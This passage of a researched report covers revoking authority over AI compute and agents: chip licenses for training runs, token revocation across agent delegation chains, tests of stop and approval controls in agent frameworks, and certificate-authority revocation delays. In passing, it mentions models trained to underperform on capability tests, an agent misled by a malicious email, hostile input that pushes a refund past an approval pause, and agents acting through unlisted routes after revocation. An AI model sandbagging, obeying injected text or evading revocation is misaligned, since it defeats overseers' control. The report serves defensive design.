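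The mixture protects against forged licenses, but it makes the chip depend on more of the authority's secrets. If the authority lost the keys for one large group of blocks, legitimate owners' chips would stop working too, permanently if the keys had no backup. The authority would need to store backups in several places, which would create more places to steal them from.

A firmware-based scheme is easier to repair. Petrie would put the regulator's public key in the firmware, so the manufacturer could replace a weak or stolen key with an update. But anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing key could install firmware that accepted forged licenses or ignored licensing.

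### Licenses only for large jobs

Petrie and colleagues propose operating licenses that would apply only to computations with certain properties, such as a size above a threshold. Each chip performs only a tiny part of a frontier run, so the second processors beside the AI chips, called guarantee processors, would exchange authenticated messages and add up the chips' shares of the job. They could then confirm that a model's total training computation was below a limit without revealing the exact figure.

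The processors could also require tests during training and stop if the model became too capable, so nobody at the authority would have to notice a problem first. But a developer might train the model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues describe preventing this as a very difficult open problem.

Their chips would also have a second, slower lease. If the owner missed a regular firmware update, due perhaps every three months, the processor would block the chip. Whoever controlled the rules could shorten this interval in an emergency, but the old interval would presumably still apply to an owner who had not yet installed the update that shortened it.

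### Counting time or counting work

A license can expire after a set time or a set amount of work. A time limit sets a definite end date, but the chip needs a clock that its owner can't set back. Nvidia's software licensing servers won't issue a license if their clock and the customer's differ by more than ten minutes, according to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*. The rule is meant to prevent clock tampering, but a common cause of refusals is a machine that didn't adjust for daylight saving time. A chip with no outside connection couldn't compare its clock with a server's.

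Petrie avoids the problem by counting clock cycles, which all AI chips can track. The chip doesn't need to know the date, but this also means an unused license never expires. An owner could save several license files and load them a year after the revocation. In the embedded design, an owner might leave a chip powered on but mostly idle and use the remaining allowance much later.

Cycles also measure useful work only roughly, because better software can get more out of each one. The embedded blocks count the operations they control, which may be data movements rather than arithmetic. To cap the total computation in a training run, an authority would therefore need something closer to the job-level measurement that Petrie and colleagues propose. If it also wanted an end date, it could write both limits into the license and have the chip stop at whichever came first.

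### Licensing a chip or a named run

The firmware and embedded designs license chips, so they can't distinguish a forbidden training run from a customer-service program. An authority could withhold the licenses, but the company would then lose everything it was running on those chips, and if the authority granted them, the company could use the chips for an unapproved run. Petrie notes that a license application could ask for the purpose and location of the chips, but the authority would need inspections or other evidence to check the answers.

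Revoking a license for a named run would stop only that run. The company could give the chips other work, so a mistaken revocation would do less harm. But the chips would have to recognize the run. Petrie leaves this to future work, suggesting licenses that permit only approved workloads or particular model weights (the numbers that make up a model). Training changes the weights at every step, so a digital fingerprint of the model would go out of date almost immediately. The chips would need to track the run from one saved copy (checkpoint) to the next. They would also have to detect whether the owner had restarted the run under another name or divided it into jobs below the threshold.

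### What companies can already withdraw

Cloud providers can already stop a single job or suspend a whole account. This gives them much of the precision that chip designers are still looking for, but only over computers they control.

Nvidia already leases licenses for its virtual GPU (vGPU) software, which lets virtual machines (simulated computers on one physical machine) share a GPU. The main products provide remote desktops and graphics workstations. A virtual machine starts with full use of the GPU even without a license. According to Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide*, after 20 minutes without one, programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs, slow down, and after 24 hours CUDA stops working. Full performance returns when the machine gets a license, although some programs may need a restart.

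A licensed machine that loses contact with the license server can keep working for up to a day by default. After that it must obtain a new license, and the user gets a warning that the old one has expired. Another edition of Nvidia's *Client Licensing User Guide* lists a setting that changes the license's duration to anything from ten minutes to seven days. The setting is on the customer's machine, which is acceptable for selling software but would defeat the purpose of a license meant to restrain the customer.

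Customers can also run the license server themselves, with no connection to Nvidia. They download a file of licenses and load it onto the server, which leases the licenses to individual machines. In recent versions this file is valid for three years, according to Nvidia's *License System User Guide*. Even if each machine's lease lasts only a day, the customer's server can apparently keep renewing it until the file expires, so residual authority could last as long as three years. An AI authority would have the same problem if it let developers run their own license servers and gave those servers long-lived permission to sign.

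| Mechanism | What runs out | What stops | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware license | Clock cycles | The whole chip | Proposal |
| Embedded off-switch | Operations in each security block | The whole chip, once enough blocks stop | Proposal |
| Operating license in a guarantee processor | A license with an expiry date | Jobs above a threshold or with other specified properties | Proposal |
| Nvidia vGPU lease | Time, one day by default | GPU computing, after 24 hours in a machine that never got a license | In use, mainly for virtual desktops and workstations |
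| Cloud account | Nothing, since the provider intervenes directly | One job or the whole account | In use under commercial terms |

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 that could put new security mechanisms into AI chips. The bill is meant to address smuggling, particularly to China, and doesn't license training. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Department would have to require, within a year of enactment, that exported chips have a mechanism that could show whether someone had illegally diverted them.

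The mechanism could be as simple as periodic inspections of the data center. Other options are company statements and signals from the chip that reveal its location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them.

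The act was one of three chip bills that lawmakers wanted to attach to the annual defense bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures on December 3, 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three and that the text could appear within days. The measures had not yet become law.

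If the act passes, a location check could reveal that licensed chips have moved. That would give a licensing authority a reason to withhold the next license, but the check itself wouldn't stop the chips. The act might also encourage manufacturers to build security features that a licensing system could later use, but they would have less reason to do so if the Commerce Department accepted inspections alone.

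### How much training a revoked license leaves

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. If the authority revokes a seven-day license just after renewing it, the developer can perform up to 2.4 × 10²⁵ more operations before it expires. The European Union's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer could train a model from scratch with more than twice that many.

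How much training a revocation prevents also depends on when it comes. Suppose the full run would take 90 days and about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations. If the authority revokes the license on day 30, the run stops by day 37 at the latest, which prevents at least 59% of the training. Revoking it on day 60 prevents at least about 26%. On day 85, a newly renewed license would outlast the run, so revoking it might stop nothing. The authority could issue one-day licenses near the end, so that at most 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations could run after a revocation, but the run would then be less tolerant of outages.

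A mistaken stop leaves the cluster idle, which costs $4.8 million a day at the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier. If the chips halt without warning, the developer also loses all work since the last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every four hours, the average loss is two hours, worth $400,000. If restarting takes another three hours, a one-day stop costs about $5.8 million in total, or 1.3% of the $432 million that the chips would cost for the whole run. This excludes the commercial cost of finishing late, which could be larger.

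### Stopping a run in good order

A chip that simply halts when its allowance reaches zero may be unable to save its part of the model. In the embedded design, for instance, some of the blocks that stop working may be the ones that move data out of the chip. The developer therefore needs to save a checkpoint while the license is still valid. An orderly stop could work like this:

1. The authority refuses the next renewal and tells the developer when the current license will end.
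2. The developer's software saves a complete checkpoint shortly before that time, and confirms that it can read the copy back.
3. The chips go idle or slow down. If the rules allow it, they continue with approved work.
4. The developer and the authority preserve the license records, the logs of the run and a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint.
5. If an appeal succeeds, the authority issues new licenses and the run continues from the checkpoint.

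The licenses for all the chips in a run should end together, because the first chips to stop could halt the run before it finishes saving a checkpoint. The software should also save a checkpoint automatically whenever the remaining allowance falls below, say, an hour, since an outage at the authority can end the license without notice. In the example above, this would almost eliminate the average loss of $400,000.

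Advance notice also helps a developer who intends to disobey, by leaving time to copy and move the model. Keeping the decision secret would gain little, because the developer will notice when the renewal fails to arrive. It would be more useful to control where the checkpoint can run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their processor could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the enclosure, so that only certain other chips could decrypt them. A legitimate developer could then resume after an appeal, but a developer who took the checkpoint to unlicensed chips couldn't use it. The simpler designs lack this protection because they leave the checkpoint as an ordinary file.

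The evidence in step 4 should later show what the chips were doing and whether they stopped. Petrie suggests that the security blocks could eventually keep a signed record of the computations they had allowed. For now, the developer's own logs would be the main record, so the authority would need copies before anyone could change them.

A stop must also be reversible. In Petrie and colleagues' design, a chip that detects tampering erases its secret keys and may disable itself permanently. They would keep this response separate from the processor that enforces licenses so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Otherwise a mistaken or forged revocation could destroy the cluster. Restarting may still be slow, because each chip needs a new license and an isolated data center may have to receive them on a physical storage device. In the example, each hour of delay costs another $200,000.

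### What a revocation cannot undo

Revoking a training license stops further training on the licensed chips, but doesn't erase what the developer has already made. If the authority revokes on day 30 of the 90-day run, the developer may have a model trained for up to 37 days. Unless something prevents the weights from leaving the chips, people may already have copied them, and the authority has no way of finding every copy. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it.

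The developer may also be able to finish the run elsewhere. On an unlicensed cluster of the same size, the remaining training would still take 53 days, plus the time needed to move. With 20,000 older chips, each half as fast, the developer would have a tenth of the computing power and need 530 days, assuming the older chips work together as efficiently as the original ones. Revocation would then delay the model by more than a year, which may be long enough for inspectors to find the new site or for other developers to make the model obsolete.

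New chips that require a license would gradually outnumber the old ones that don't. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If every new chip required a license and owners kept all their old ones, the old chips' share of computing power would fall to a sixteenth after 40 months, but they would still have as much computing power as before.

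A firmware update could bring many of the chips under the scheme much sooner. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update, or that manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. An owner planning an unlicensed run would have the most to gain from refusing, and could do so by keeping the chips offline and giving up the warranty.

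## Withdrawing authority from running AI agents

A training run stops when its chips stop, but an AI agent is harder to stop because it can hand parts of its work to programs on other companies' computers. Those programs may keep running after the agent has lost its credentials or shut down. Engineers have proposed ways to find this leftover work and to limit the damage from any that goes undetected. Nearly all the evidence for these proposals comes from simulations and small experiments.

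### What outlives a revoked token

Suppose a company asks an agent to restock a warehouse and gives it an access token, a credential that online services accept as permission for certain actions. By noon the agent has done four things:

- It has asked another company's agent to book a freight carrier.
- It has given the freight agent a narrower token, derived from its own, that allows spending up to $5,000.
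- It has sent a purchase order, which is waiting in a supplier's queue.
- It has scheduled a job that will pay a deposit at midnight.

The company then discovers that a malicious email has misled its agent, and revokes the original token. The agent can no longer use that token with any service that checks for revocation, but the work it has already started may continue. The freight agent's token still has a valid signature and has not expired. The supplier checked the original token when it accepted the order and may not check again before shipping. The midnight payment may run under the scheduler's own account.

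*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case. Even after a controller receives confirmation that a task is canceled, revokes the first token and sees the agent's program exit, a message already in a queue can still turn a reservation into a completed transaction. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another, don't rule this out. Under both of these common protocols, canceling a task is a request that the other side tries to honor.

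An agent delegates when it passes some of its authority to another agent, task or service. This creates a chain of authority, much like a chain of web certificates. A browser checks the whole certificate chain when it connects, so once it knows that a certificate high in the chain is revoked, it rejects every certificate below it. A purchase order that an agent has placed in a queue may have no such chain attached, and often nobody checks it again.

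Agents may also need revocation more often than websites do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists reasons for revocation, including a finished task, a removed tool, a changed prompt or model, corrupted memory and unusual behavior. It recommends giving each agent a permanent identity and narrow permissions that expire quickly. It also includes a suspended state. The web's rules forbid this for certificates, but it would suit a company that wants to investigate before deciding whether to revoke.

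### Getting the news from the issuer to the gateway

Most online services manage access tokens with OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. An authorization server issues the tokens, and since 2013 an extension has let programs request that the server cancel a particular token. But a gateway that checks only the signature and expiry date will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires.

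In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) conclude that a token is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke if services check it entirely offline. An online check solves this but slows every transaction, a delay they consider acceptable in most cases. In their proposal, a service follows the chain of grants back to the user, so the user can stop a whole team of agents by revoking the coordinator's token. Such a revocation would stop the freight agent in the example from making new bookings, but only with services that perform the check.

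The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, takes the opposite approach. Organizations use it to notify one another of security events, such as a revoked session, in nearly real time. The sender can push each notice to the recipient, or the recipient can ask for new ones. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping agents' keys in secure hardware and destroying an agent's keys when such a notice arrives. The agent could then no longer sign new requests, but the purchase order would stay in the supplier's queue.

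A recipient can acknowledge a notice without acting on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) showed this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, using 16 rented cloud servers. An identity server sent Shared Signals notices to two receivers, each of which had to update four gateways. When the researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways, that receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice. Its gateways nevertheless accepted all 112 of the calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total, and all 112 took effect. No calls took effect when the connection worked.

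The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of servers. The experiment shows that an acknowledgment can hide a complete failure at some gateways. The failure rate of almost 50% does not indicate how often this happens, because the researchers chose in advance which gateways to cut off.

The team also tested a live agent that could react to refusals on ten tasks, each run twice. With updated gateways, all 31 calls after the revocation failed. Outdated gateways allowed 344 calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases. The researchers therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and separate records from the affected services show no further changes.

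### Why chains of delegation are harder

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls revocation in delegation chains "largely unsolved". According to South, existing OAuth systems work well when one organization controls both the agent and its tools, but have trouble when agents delegate to other agents, especially across organizations.

The difficulty of revocation depends on how agents delegate. An agent can ask the authorization server to issue a narrower token for its helper. The server then has a record of the new token and can revoke it, but every delegation requires contact with the server. With the Macaroon and Biscuit token formats, an agent can instead add restrictions to its own token and pass the result on without contacting the server. This is fast and works offline, but the server may never have a record of the new token or of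 which services will receive it.

A service could reject all the derived tokens at once by checking whether the original grant was still valid, but offline delegation was meant to avoid that online check. Shared Signals doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the sender has to know whom to notify. Agents that are offline at the time are a further problem. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an agent's "grandchild" could later present a saved permission that depended on a revoked ancestor.

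### Limiting what a late revocation allows

Designers can limit what an agent can do before a late revocation arrives. The simplest way is to issue tokens that expire quickly. A revoked agent with a five-minute token can keep working for at most five minutes, but at 100 operations a second it could complete 30,000 in that time. If agents renew their tokens halfway through, they can keep working through any issuer outage of up to two and a half minutes, and a million agents would send the issuer about 6,700 renewal requests a second.

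Heartbeats are short signed messages that keep a credential valid. A parent agent sends them to each agent it has delegated to, and a gateway refuses any agent whose last heartbeat is too old. Zhu and Wang note that this limits how long authority survives after an agent loses its controller. Heartbeats also spread the work of renewal across the parents. But delays can add up along a chain of agents. If each heartbeat is valid for 30 seconds and the gateway checks only the latest one, the fourth agent in a chain might continue for two minutes, because each parent can send a last heartbeat just before its own authority ends. A gateway that checked every link in the chain would stop all the agents within 30 seconds.

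South suggests limiting the number of operations instead of the time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compared the two approaches in a simulation of an agent performing 100 operations a second. After a revocation, the agent completed 6,000 more operations with a 60-second token, 2,400 with delayed status checks and 500 when the revocation took five seconds to arrive. With a limit of 50 operations per credential, it completed 50. These results provide little evidence about real systems because they follow almost directly from the assumptions. For example, 60 seconds at 100 operations a second is 6,000.

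An operation limit also leaves fast agents vulnerable to short issuer outages, which the totals don't show. At 100 operations a second, the agent uses up its 50 operations in half a second and then has to contact the issuer, so even a one-second outage would interrupt it. An agent that acts once a minute could keep working through an outage of up to 50 minutes. But a revoked agent could save its remaining operations for months, much as a chip's owner could save unused licenses, so the credential also needs an expiry date.

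Parakhin's guarantee applies to each credential separately. If an agent starts 1,000 others and each receives a credential for 50 operations, they could together perform 50,000 operations after a revocation. Spending limits have the same problem. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an agent that may buy only one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. To prevent this, the agents have to draw on a shared allowance, and the system must check what remains and reserve it in one indivisible step. Otherwise both agents could see one item left and both buy it. Tracking the shared allowance requires the online contact that some delegation schemes try to avoid.

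A count also treats all operations alike, although reading a web page is harmless compared with transferring a million dollars. A sensible limit would allow many reads but few or no payments between checks.

### Revoking one link without stopping everyone

Agents often share helpers, so revoking a whole branch of a delegation chain can stop legitimate work. Suppose the freight agent also works for the company's sales department under a separate permission, and the company wants to end only the warehouse's delegation to that agent.

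*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which agents lose authority when the company revokes a delegation. Each agent's authority comes through one or more chains of delegations that start from trusted sources called roots. An agent loses its authority if and only if every chain from a root to that agent includes the revoked delegation.

VERA applies this rule across organizations, using signed records of each delegation. The researchers tested it on 500 runs of 25 controlled workflows. In all 320 cases where a shared agent still had another source of authority, VERA kept the agent running, while revoking the whole branch would have stopped it. Revoking only the agents an organization can see made the opposite error, missing agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed into another organization.

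A company needs to apply the rule carefully when it revokes several delegations at once. If the freight agent has two sources of authority, removing either one leaves it authorized, but removing both does not. Software that worked out the effect of each revocation separately and combined the answers would leave the agent running. In simulated networks, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

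Shared helpers may be common in practice. The researchers extracted 47 workflow diagrams from 28 public applications, and 31 of them contained a component with more than one parent. The diagrams show how programs are connected but not which permissions companies have granted.

VERA determines which agents should lose authority but doesn't deliver the revocations, so gateways that never receive them will keep accepting those agents. Under its rule, one surviving permission is enough, so a task that needs two approvals would require a different rule. If someone has taken control of the freight agent itself, the company should revoke all of the agent's authority, including what the sales department delegated to it.

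### Do stop controls stop an agent?

A company can also try to halt the agent's program. Most agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, let a person cancel a run or pause it until someone approves an action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls work in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

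Khan wrote small test programs without an AI model, so that the results would depend only on the frameworks. The programs recorded when each action took effect relative to a pause, rejection, cancellation or time limit. Five of the six frameworks could pause for approval before an action, but in all five an action could still take effect during the pause, too early for a rejection to stop it. The sixth, CrewAI, offered only a review after the action. In every framework, an action took effect in at least one test after the framework had reported the run as canceled.

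Every framework except the JavaScript version of LangGraph handled at least one test correctly, which suggests that the failures are avoidable. Khan describes the failures as a mismatch between what the controls appear to guarantee and what they do, and leaves open whether each is a bug or a design choice.

The next experiment used real AI models with LangGraph. In 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%, an action ran despite the pause. Each of the four models had 300 runs, and the number of failures varied widely: 133 for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek. But Khan used only three tasks, chosen because they had produced the failure before, so the 18% doesn't estimate how often approval pauses fail in ordinary use.

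To get closer to ordinary use, Khan examined customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark. The conditions behind the earlier failures never occurred in 71 relevant cases, because the models tended to make changes one at a time. Khan therefore calls the gap in ordinary use "latent". A more serious variant of the conditions did occur in 9 of GPT-4o's 52 cases, but in none of Claude's. The protection came mostly from how the models behaved, which could change with the next model or a different kind of task. An attacker can also cause the failure deliberately. In a separate experiment with hostile input, an unauthorized refund went through despite the pause in 121 of 400 runs.

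There is much less evidence from real deployments. Khan found 13 relevant public bug reports in three projects, including reports of actions repeated after a restart and canceled runs that continued. Five reports concerned the weakness behind the approval failure, but none described an action that took effect while someone was deciding. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such reports, because many users never notice or report a problem.

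Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve any action with an outside effect before it can proceed. It holds an action until a person decides, refuses rejected actions, blocks duplicates and admits nothing more from a canceled run. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate, no action escaped. It also stopped the refund in all 400 runs with hostile input. SoundGate added about a millisecond to each write, and it refused no legitimate changes while the agents completed ordinary benchmark tasks.

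A gate like this is also a good place to revoke an agent's authority, since one instruction can block all the agent's future actions, provided they all pass through the gate. Khan's design can use the operating system to block network traffic that goes around the gate, but it doesn't by itself close other routes, such as shared files. The gate also can't stop work it has already admitted, like the purchase order in the supplier's queue.

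The table compares the remedies for an agent that performs 100 operations a second. We assume that parents send a heartbeat every 10 seconds and that each heartbeat is valid for 30 seconds.

| Remedy | Delay after revocation | Load | During a network failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens | Up to five minutes, or 30,000 operations | One renewal every two and a half minutes | All agents stop when their tokens expire | Established practice for other software |
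| Heartbeats | Up to 30 seconds, or longer in a chain if gateways check only the last link | Six messages a minute for each delegation | Agents below the broken connection stop | Proposal |
| Limit of 50 operations | Up to 50 operations per credential | Two renewals a second | The agent stops within half a second | Simulation |
| Revoking one delegation (VERA) | As long as the message takes to arrive | About half a second of checking per revocation in a network of 2,000 agents | Gateways that miss the message keep accepting the agent | Replays of controlled workflows |
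| Gate for every outside action | As long as the gate takes to learn of the revocation | One check per action | The agent can't act if it can't reach the gate | Experiments with released frameworks |

These remedies work best together. A company could send every payment through a gate and use five-minute tokens for routine reading, with an operation limit in case an agent suddenly speeds up. It could then cut off most new actions quickly, but it still wouldn't know whether any old work remained.

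### Proving that no old authority remains

Zhu and Wang's paper on long-running agents proposes a way to find out. They call the goal root-scoped quiescence, which means that a particular grant of authority can no longer cause any new action. Other work can continue under other grants. In the warehouse example, the procedure would go like this:

1. **The cut.** The company permanently records that the warehouse grant has ended. From then on, its authorization server issues no new tokens under that grant and doesn't extend old ones. This doesn't yet affect the supplier or the freight agent.
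2. **The fences.** Each service that could act on the grant marks a point in its own log, after which it refuses any action that depends on the grant. It also provides a receipt for each relevant action that it accepted earlier. Because each service uses the order of its own log, the services don't need to agree on the exact time.
3. **Messages in transit.** Every message that passes work from one service to another has a unique number. The company matches each one sent before the cut with a record that the recipient accepted it, rejected it or let it expire.
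4. **The verdict.** A separate program checks the evidence and decides whether the old authority has stopped.

Step 3 is necessary because two services can both correctly report that they have no unfinished work while a message is still traveling between them, and the work starts again when that message arrives. Computer scientists have studied this problem since at least the 1980s, when they developed methods for detecting whether a computation spread across many machines had finished.

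The checker can return three verdicts. "Quiescent", or stopped, means that every fence is in place and the company has accounted for all the old work. "Not quiescent" means that the checker has found something that can still act, such as the midnight payment. "Indeterminate" means that it can't tell, perhaps because a service hasn't replied. Unlike a browser that soft-fails, which accepts a certificate when its revocation check gets no reply, the checker never treats a missing reply as "stopped", no matter how long the company waits.

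The procedure also covers agents shared between departments. If the freight agent has a separate permission from the sales department that covers a remaining warehouse task, it can move the task to that permission. Relabeling the task as sales work isn't enough. The move requires a new authorization decision and a signed record, and it can't expand the task.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, all of which produced the expected result. Canceling the task didn't prevent a late action in either of the two cases that used cancellation alone. A cut without a fence also failed in the one case that used it. With both a cut and a fence, the service rejected the late action in all four cases, including one where the system restarted and one where a program was using outdated records. A separately written checker confirmed all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers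 had deliberately falsified.

These tests show that the fence caused the difference in outcome, since the late action was otherwise the same. But they all ran locally, used harmless records in place of real actions, and involved no outside services. The researchers wrote both the system and the test cases. The results don't show whether a bank, a mail provider and a cloud company could carry out the procedure together, or how long it would take.

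The researchers also prove mathematically that, under stated assumptions, the procedure never gives a false "stopped" verdict. The proof assumes, among other things, that the company has a complete list of every service and route through which the old authority could act, and that each service enforces its fence and reports accurately. An agent that found an unlisted route could keep working after the company received the certificate.

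### Services that give no evidence, and actions already taken

Some services will provide neither a fence nor a list of unfinished work. Zhu and Wang show why no amount of checking elsewhere can make up for this. A service with nothing left to do can look identical from outside to one holding a delayed instruction that will run tomorrow, so a checker can't reliably tell them apart. If the service never provides more evidence, the verdict stays "indeterminate".

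A company can reduce this risk before giving an agent any authority. It could limit agents to services that offer fences and receipts, or send requests to other services through a gate that allows only actions which finish immediately. For an existing service, it could at least ask the provider to close the account, though it might still not learn whether earlier instructions remained.

Even a verdict of "stopped" doesn't undo what an agent has already done. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* explains that what revocation can prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. If the company revokes authority at noon, it can still prevent the midnight payment. It may be able to stop the purchase order if the supplier checks that the agent's authority is still valid before accepting the order for shipment. If the freight agent has already booked a carrier, canceling the booking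 is a new action that needs its own authorization and may cost money. If the agent has sent confidential prices to a competitor, revocation can't recall them.

The company may not know which of these situations it is in. A payment service might complete a request but lose its connection before replying. Resending the request could be safe if the service recognizes duplicates, but it may not reveal whether the first payment went through. The company would have to get that record separately before deciding whether to ask for its money back.

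## Revoking on time when services depend on the certificate

Revocation requires an issuer that is willing to revoke, as well as a working channel for sending the message. Certificate authorities (CAs) must revoke faulty certificates within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. In three large cases since 2020, a CA knew about the fault and the deadline but still revoked late, largely because it feared disrupting working services. An authority that authorizes AI compute would have fewer holders to deal with, but each would have far more to lose if its compute were stopped.

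### Which faults start which clock

The CA/Browser Forum's rulebook sets the 24-hour deadline for faults that could easily let an impostor in. It applies when:

- the holder requests revocation, or tells the CA that nobody authorized the original application;
- the CA obtains evidence that someone else has the private key, or learns of an easy way to calculate it from the public key; or
- the CA obtains evidence that its check of who controlled the domain was unreliable.

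For other faults, the CA should revoke within 24 hours and must revoke within five days. *SHECA* (wangjiatai, 2025), an incident report from a Chinese CA, quotes this second list of faults in full. The list covers inaccurate information, misconduct by the holder, and the holder's loss of the domain. It also covers any departure from the rulebook or the CA's own published policy, however slight, so a typing error in a policy document can put millions of certificates under the five-day deadline. Certificates that are short-lived enough not to need revocation are exempt.

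Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations* explains that CAs need time to investigate a reported problem, and that the five-day limit keeps them from investigating forever. Nobody can extend the limit. When SHECA applied "to the community" for eight more days in October 2025, another participant replied that CAs could not apply for extensions and never had been able to.

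### Let's Encrypt, 2020

Domain owners can publish a CAA record, which names the CAs that may issue certificates for their domain. Let's Encrypt had to check this record no more than eight hours before issuing a certificate. If an application contained several domain names that needed a fresh check, however, its software picked one of them and checked it repeatedly. An owner could therefore forbid Let's Encrypt to issue certificates for a domain and, for about the next 30 days, Let's Encrypt might issue one anyway. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) traces the bug to July 2019. The deadline was five days (all times are UTC):

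- February 29, 03:08: Let's Encrypt confirms the bug. It stops issuing certificates two minutes later and has a fix in place by 05:22.
- March 5, 03:00: The deadline passes. Let's Encrypt has revoked 1,711,396 of the 3,048,289 certificates, or 56%.
- March 7: It has revoked another 295,799. Just over a million remain.
- May 29: The last of them has expired or been through revocation, 85 days after the deadline.

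Before the revocation deadline, Aas posted in *Let's Encrypt*, an entry in Mozilla's public incident tracker, to ask the root programs for an exemption. Mozilla replied that it doesn't grant exceptions. A CA has to decide for itself whether revoking on time would do more harm than missing the deadline. If it chooses to be late, it must explain why, publish a schedule and accept a finding in its next audit.

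Let's Encrypt began with the certificates that were safe to revoke or looked dangerous. Holders had already replaced about 1.7 million, so revoking those would break nothing. Another 445, or one in 6,850 of the total, were for domains whose CAA records forbade Let's Encrypt to issue certificates when it found the bug. These were the most likely to be held by someone unauthorized. Let's Encrypt revoked both groups on time.

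Of the 1.3 million certificates left at the deadline, 65% were still in use. Let's Encrypt argued that people who met an error page would look up how to turn off revocation checks and never turn them back on. (The top search result for Firefox's error message explained how.) It also argued that others would get used to ignoring warnings. This prediction came from the organization that had made the mistake, and Chrome's users would probably have noticed little, since Chrome checked only a small selection of revocations. But with the 445 already revoked, revoking the rest on time would have added very little security while breaking hundreds of thousands of certificates in daily use.

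Let's Encrypt then looked for newly replaced certificates twice a week and revoked them. By May 4, 124,940 were left, compared with the 532,821 it had expected if it only waited for expiry. It also promised a way for CAs to tell websites' software to renew early, which it later built and used in the May 2026 incident.

### DigiCert, 2024

An applicant can prove control of a domain by publishing a random code in its public address records. In one version of this check, the code had to begin with an underscore, and DigiCert had sometimes left it out. Some services let strangers create ordinary subdomains but reserve names that begin with an underscore, so a stranger could in principle have passed the weaker check. Because the fault concerned control of the domain, DigiCert had 24 hours. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, gives the sequence of events:

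- July 29, 02:17: DigiCert files a first report of the fault.
- July 29, 22:36: It has a list of the certificates and tells customers that it will revoke them within 24 hours.
- July 30, 11:33: It learns that a customer, Alegeus Technologies, has asked a court for a temporary order against revocation.
- July 30, 19:01: The court grants the order.
- July 30, 19:52: DigiCert postpones all the revocations, until August 3 at the latest.
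- August 1: Requests for special treatment overwhelm its staff.
- August 3, 20:47: DigiCert has revoked all 83,267 certificates.

DigiCert started the 24-hour clock when it had the list of certificates, about 20 hours after its first report. It said the guidelines were ambiguous about when the clock should start. A short deadline is less effective if the issuer can choose when it begins.

The court order explains only part of the delay, because it protected one customer and DigiCert gave extra time to everyone. Root programs and customers had been discussing the danger to critical infrastructure with DigiCert since early that morning. Chrome's root program told DigiCert that the program itself had no authority to grant exceptions and wasn't demanding that the company either revoke on time or delay. It accepted that customers faced real difficulties with major implications for critical infrastructure,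 and said it wouldn't sanction DigiCert for this one delay.

The order still shows how quickly a customer can act. Alegeus got it less than eight hours after DigiCert learned of the request, even though DigiCert confirmed that Alegeus had accepted terms allowing this kind of revocation. One participant in the public discussion argued that DigiCert could have shown the court those terms at once and perhaps revoked days earlier. Another concluded that DigiCert should have revoked first and told customers afterwards, leaving them no time to go to court. That would have met the deadline but cut off critical services whose operators had done nothing wrong.

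Many customers didn't see DigiCert's warning within the 24 hours. Some mistook the email for phishing, and others didn't log in to the account page where DigiCert had posted a banner. Most had no automatic way to replace a certificate, and some who did still needed more than a day.

The review of exceptions went worse. DigiCert had first planned to refuse all delays, so it had no record of who might have a good reason for one. Once it announced a postponement, many customers reported exceptional circumstances, and the staff who had to judge these claims were also helping customers replace certificates. Encryption Consulting puts the number of affected customers at roughly 6,800. Spending 15 minutes on a claim from each of them would have taken 1,700 hours, or 71 people working around the clock for a day. DigiCert gave up on reviewing claims and gave everyone who still had certificates to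 replace until August 3, even though it believed most customers probably didn't qualify for an exception.

### Microsoft, 2025

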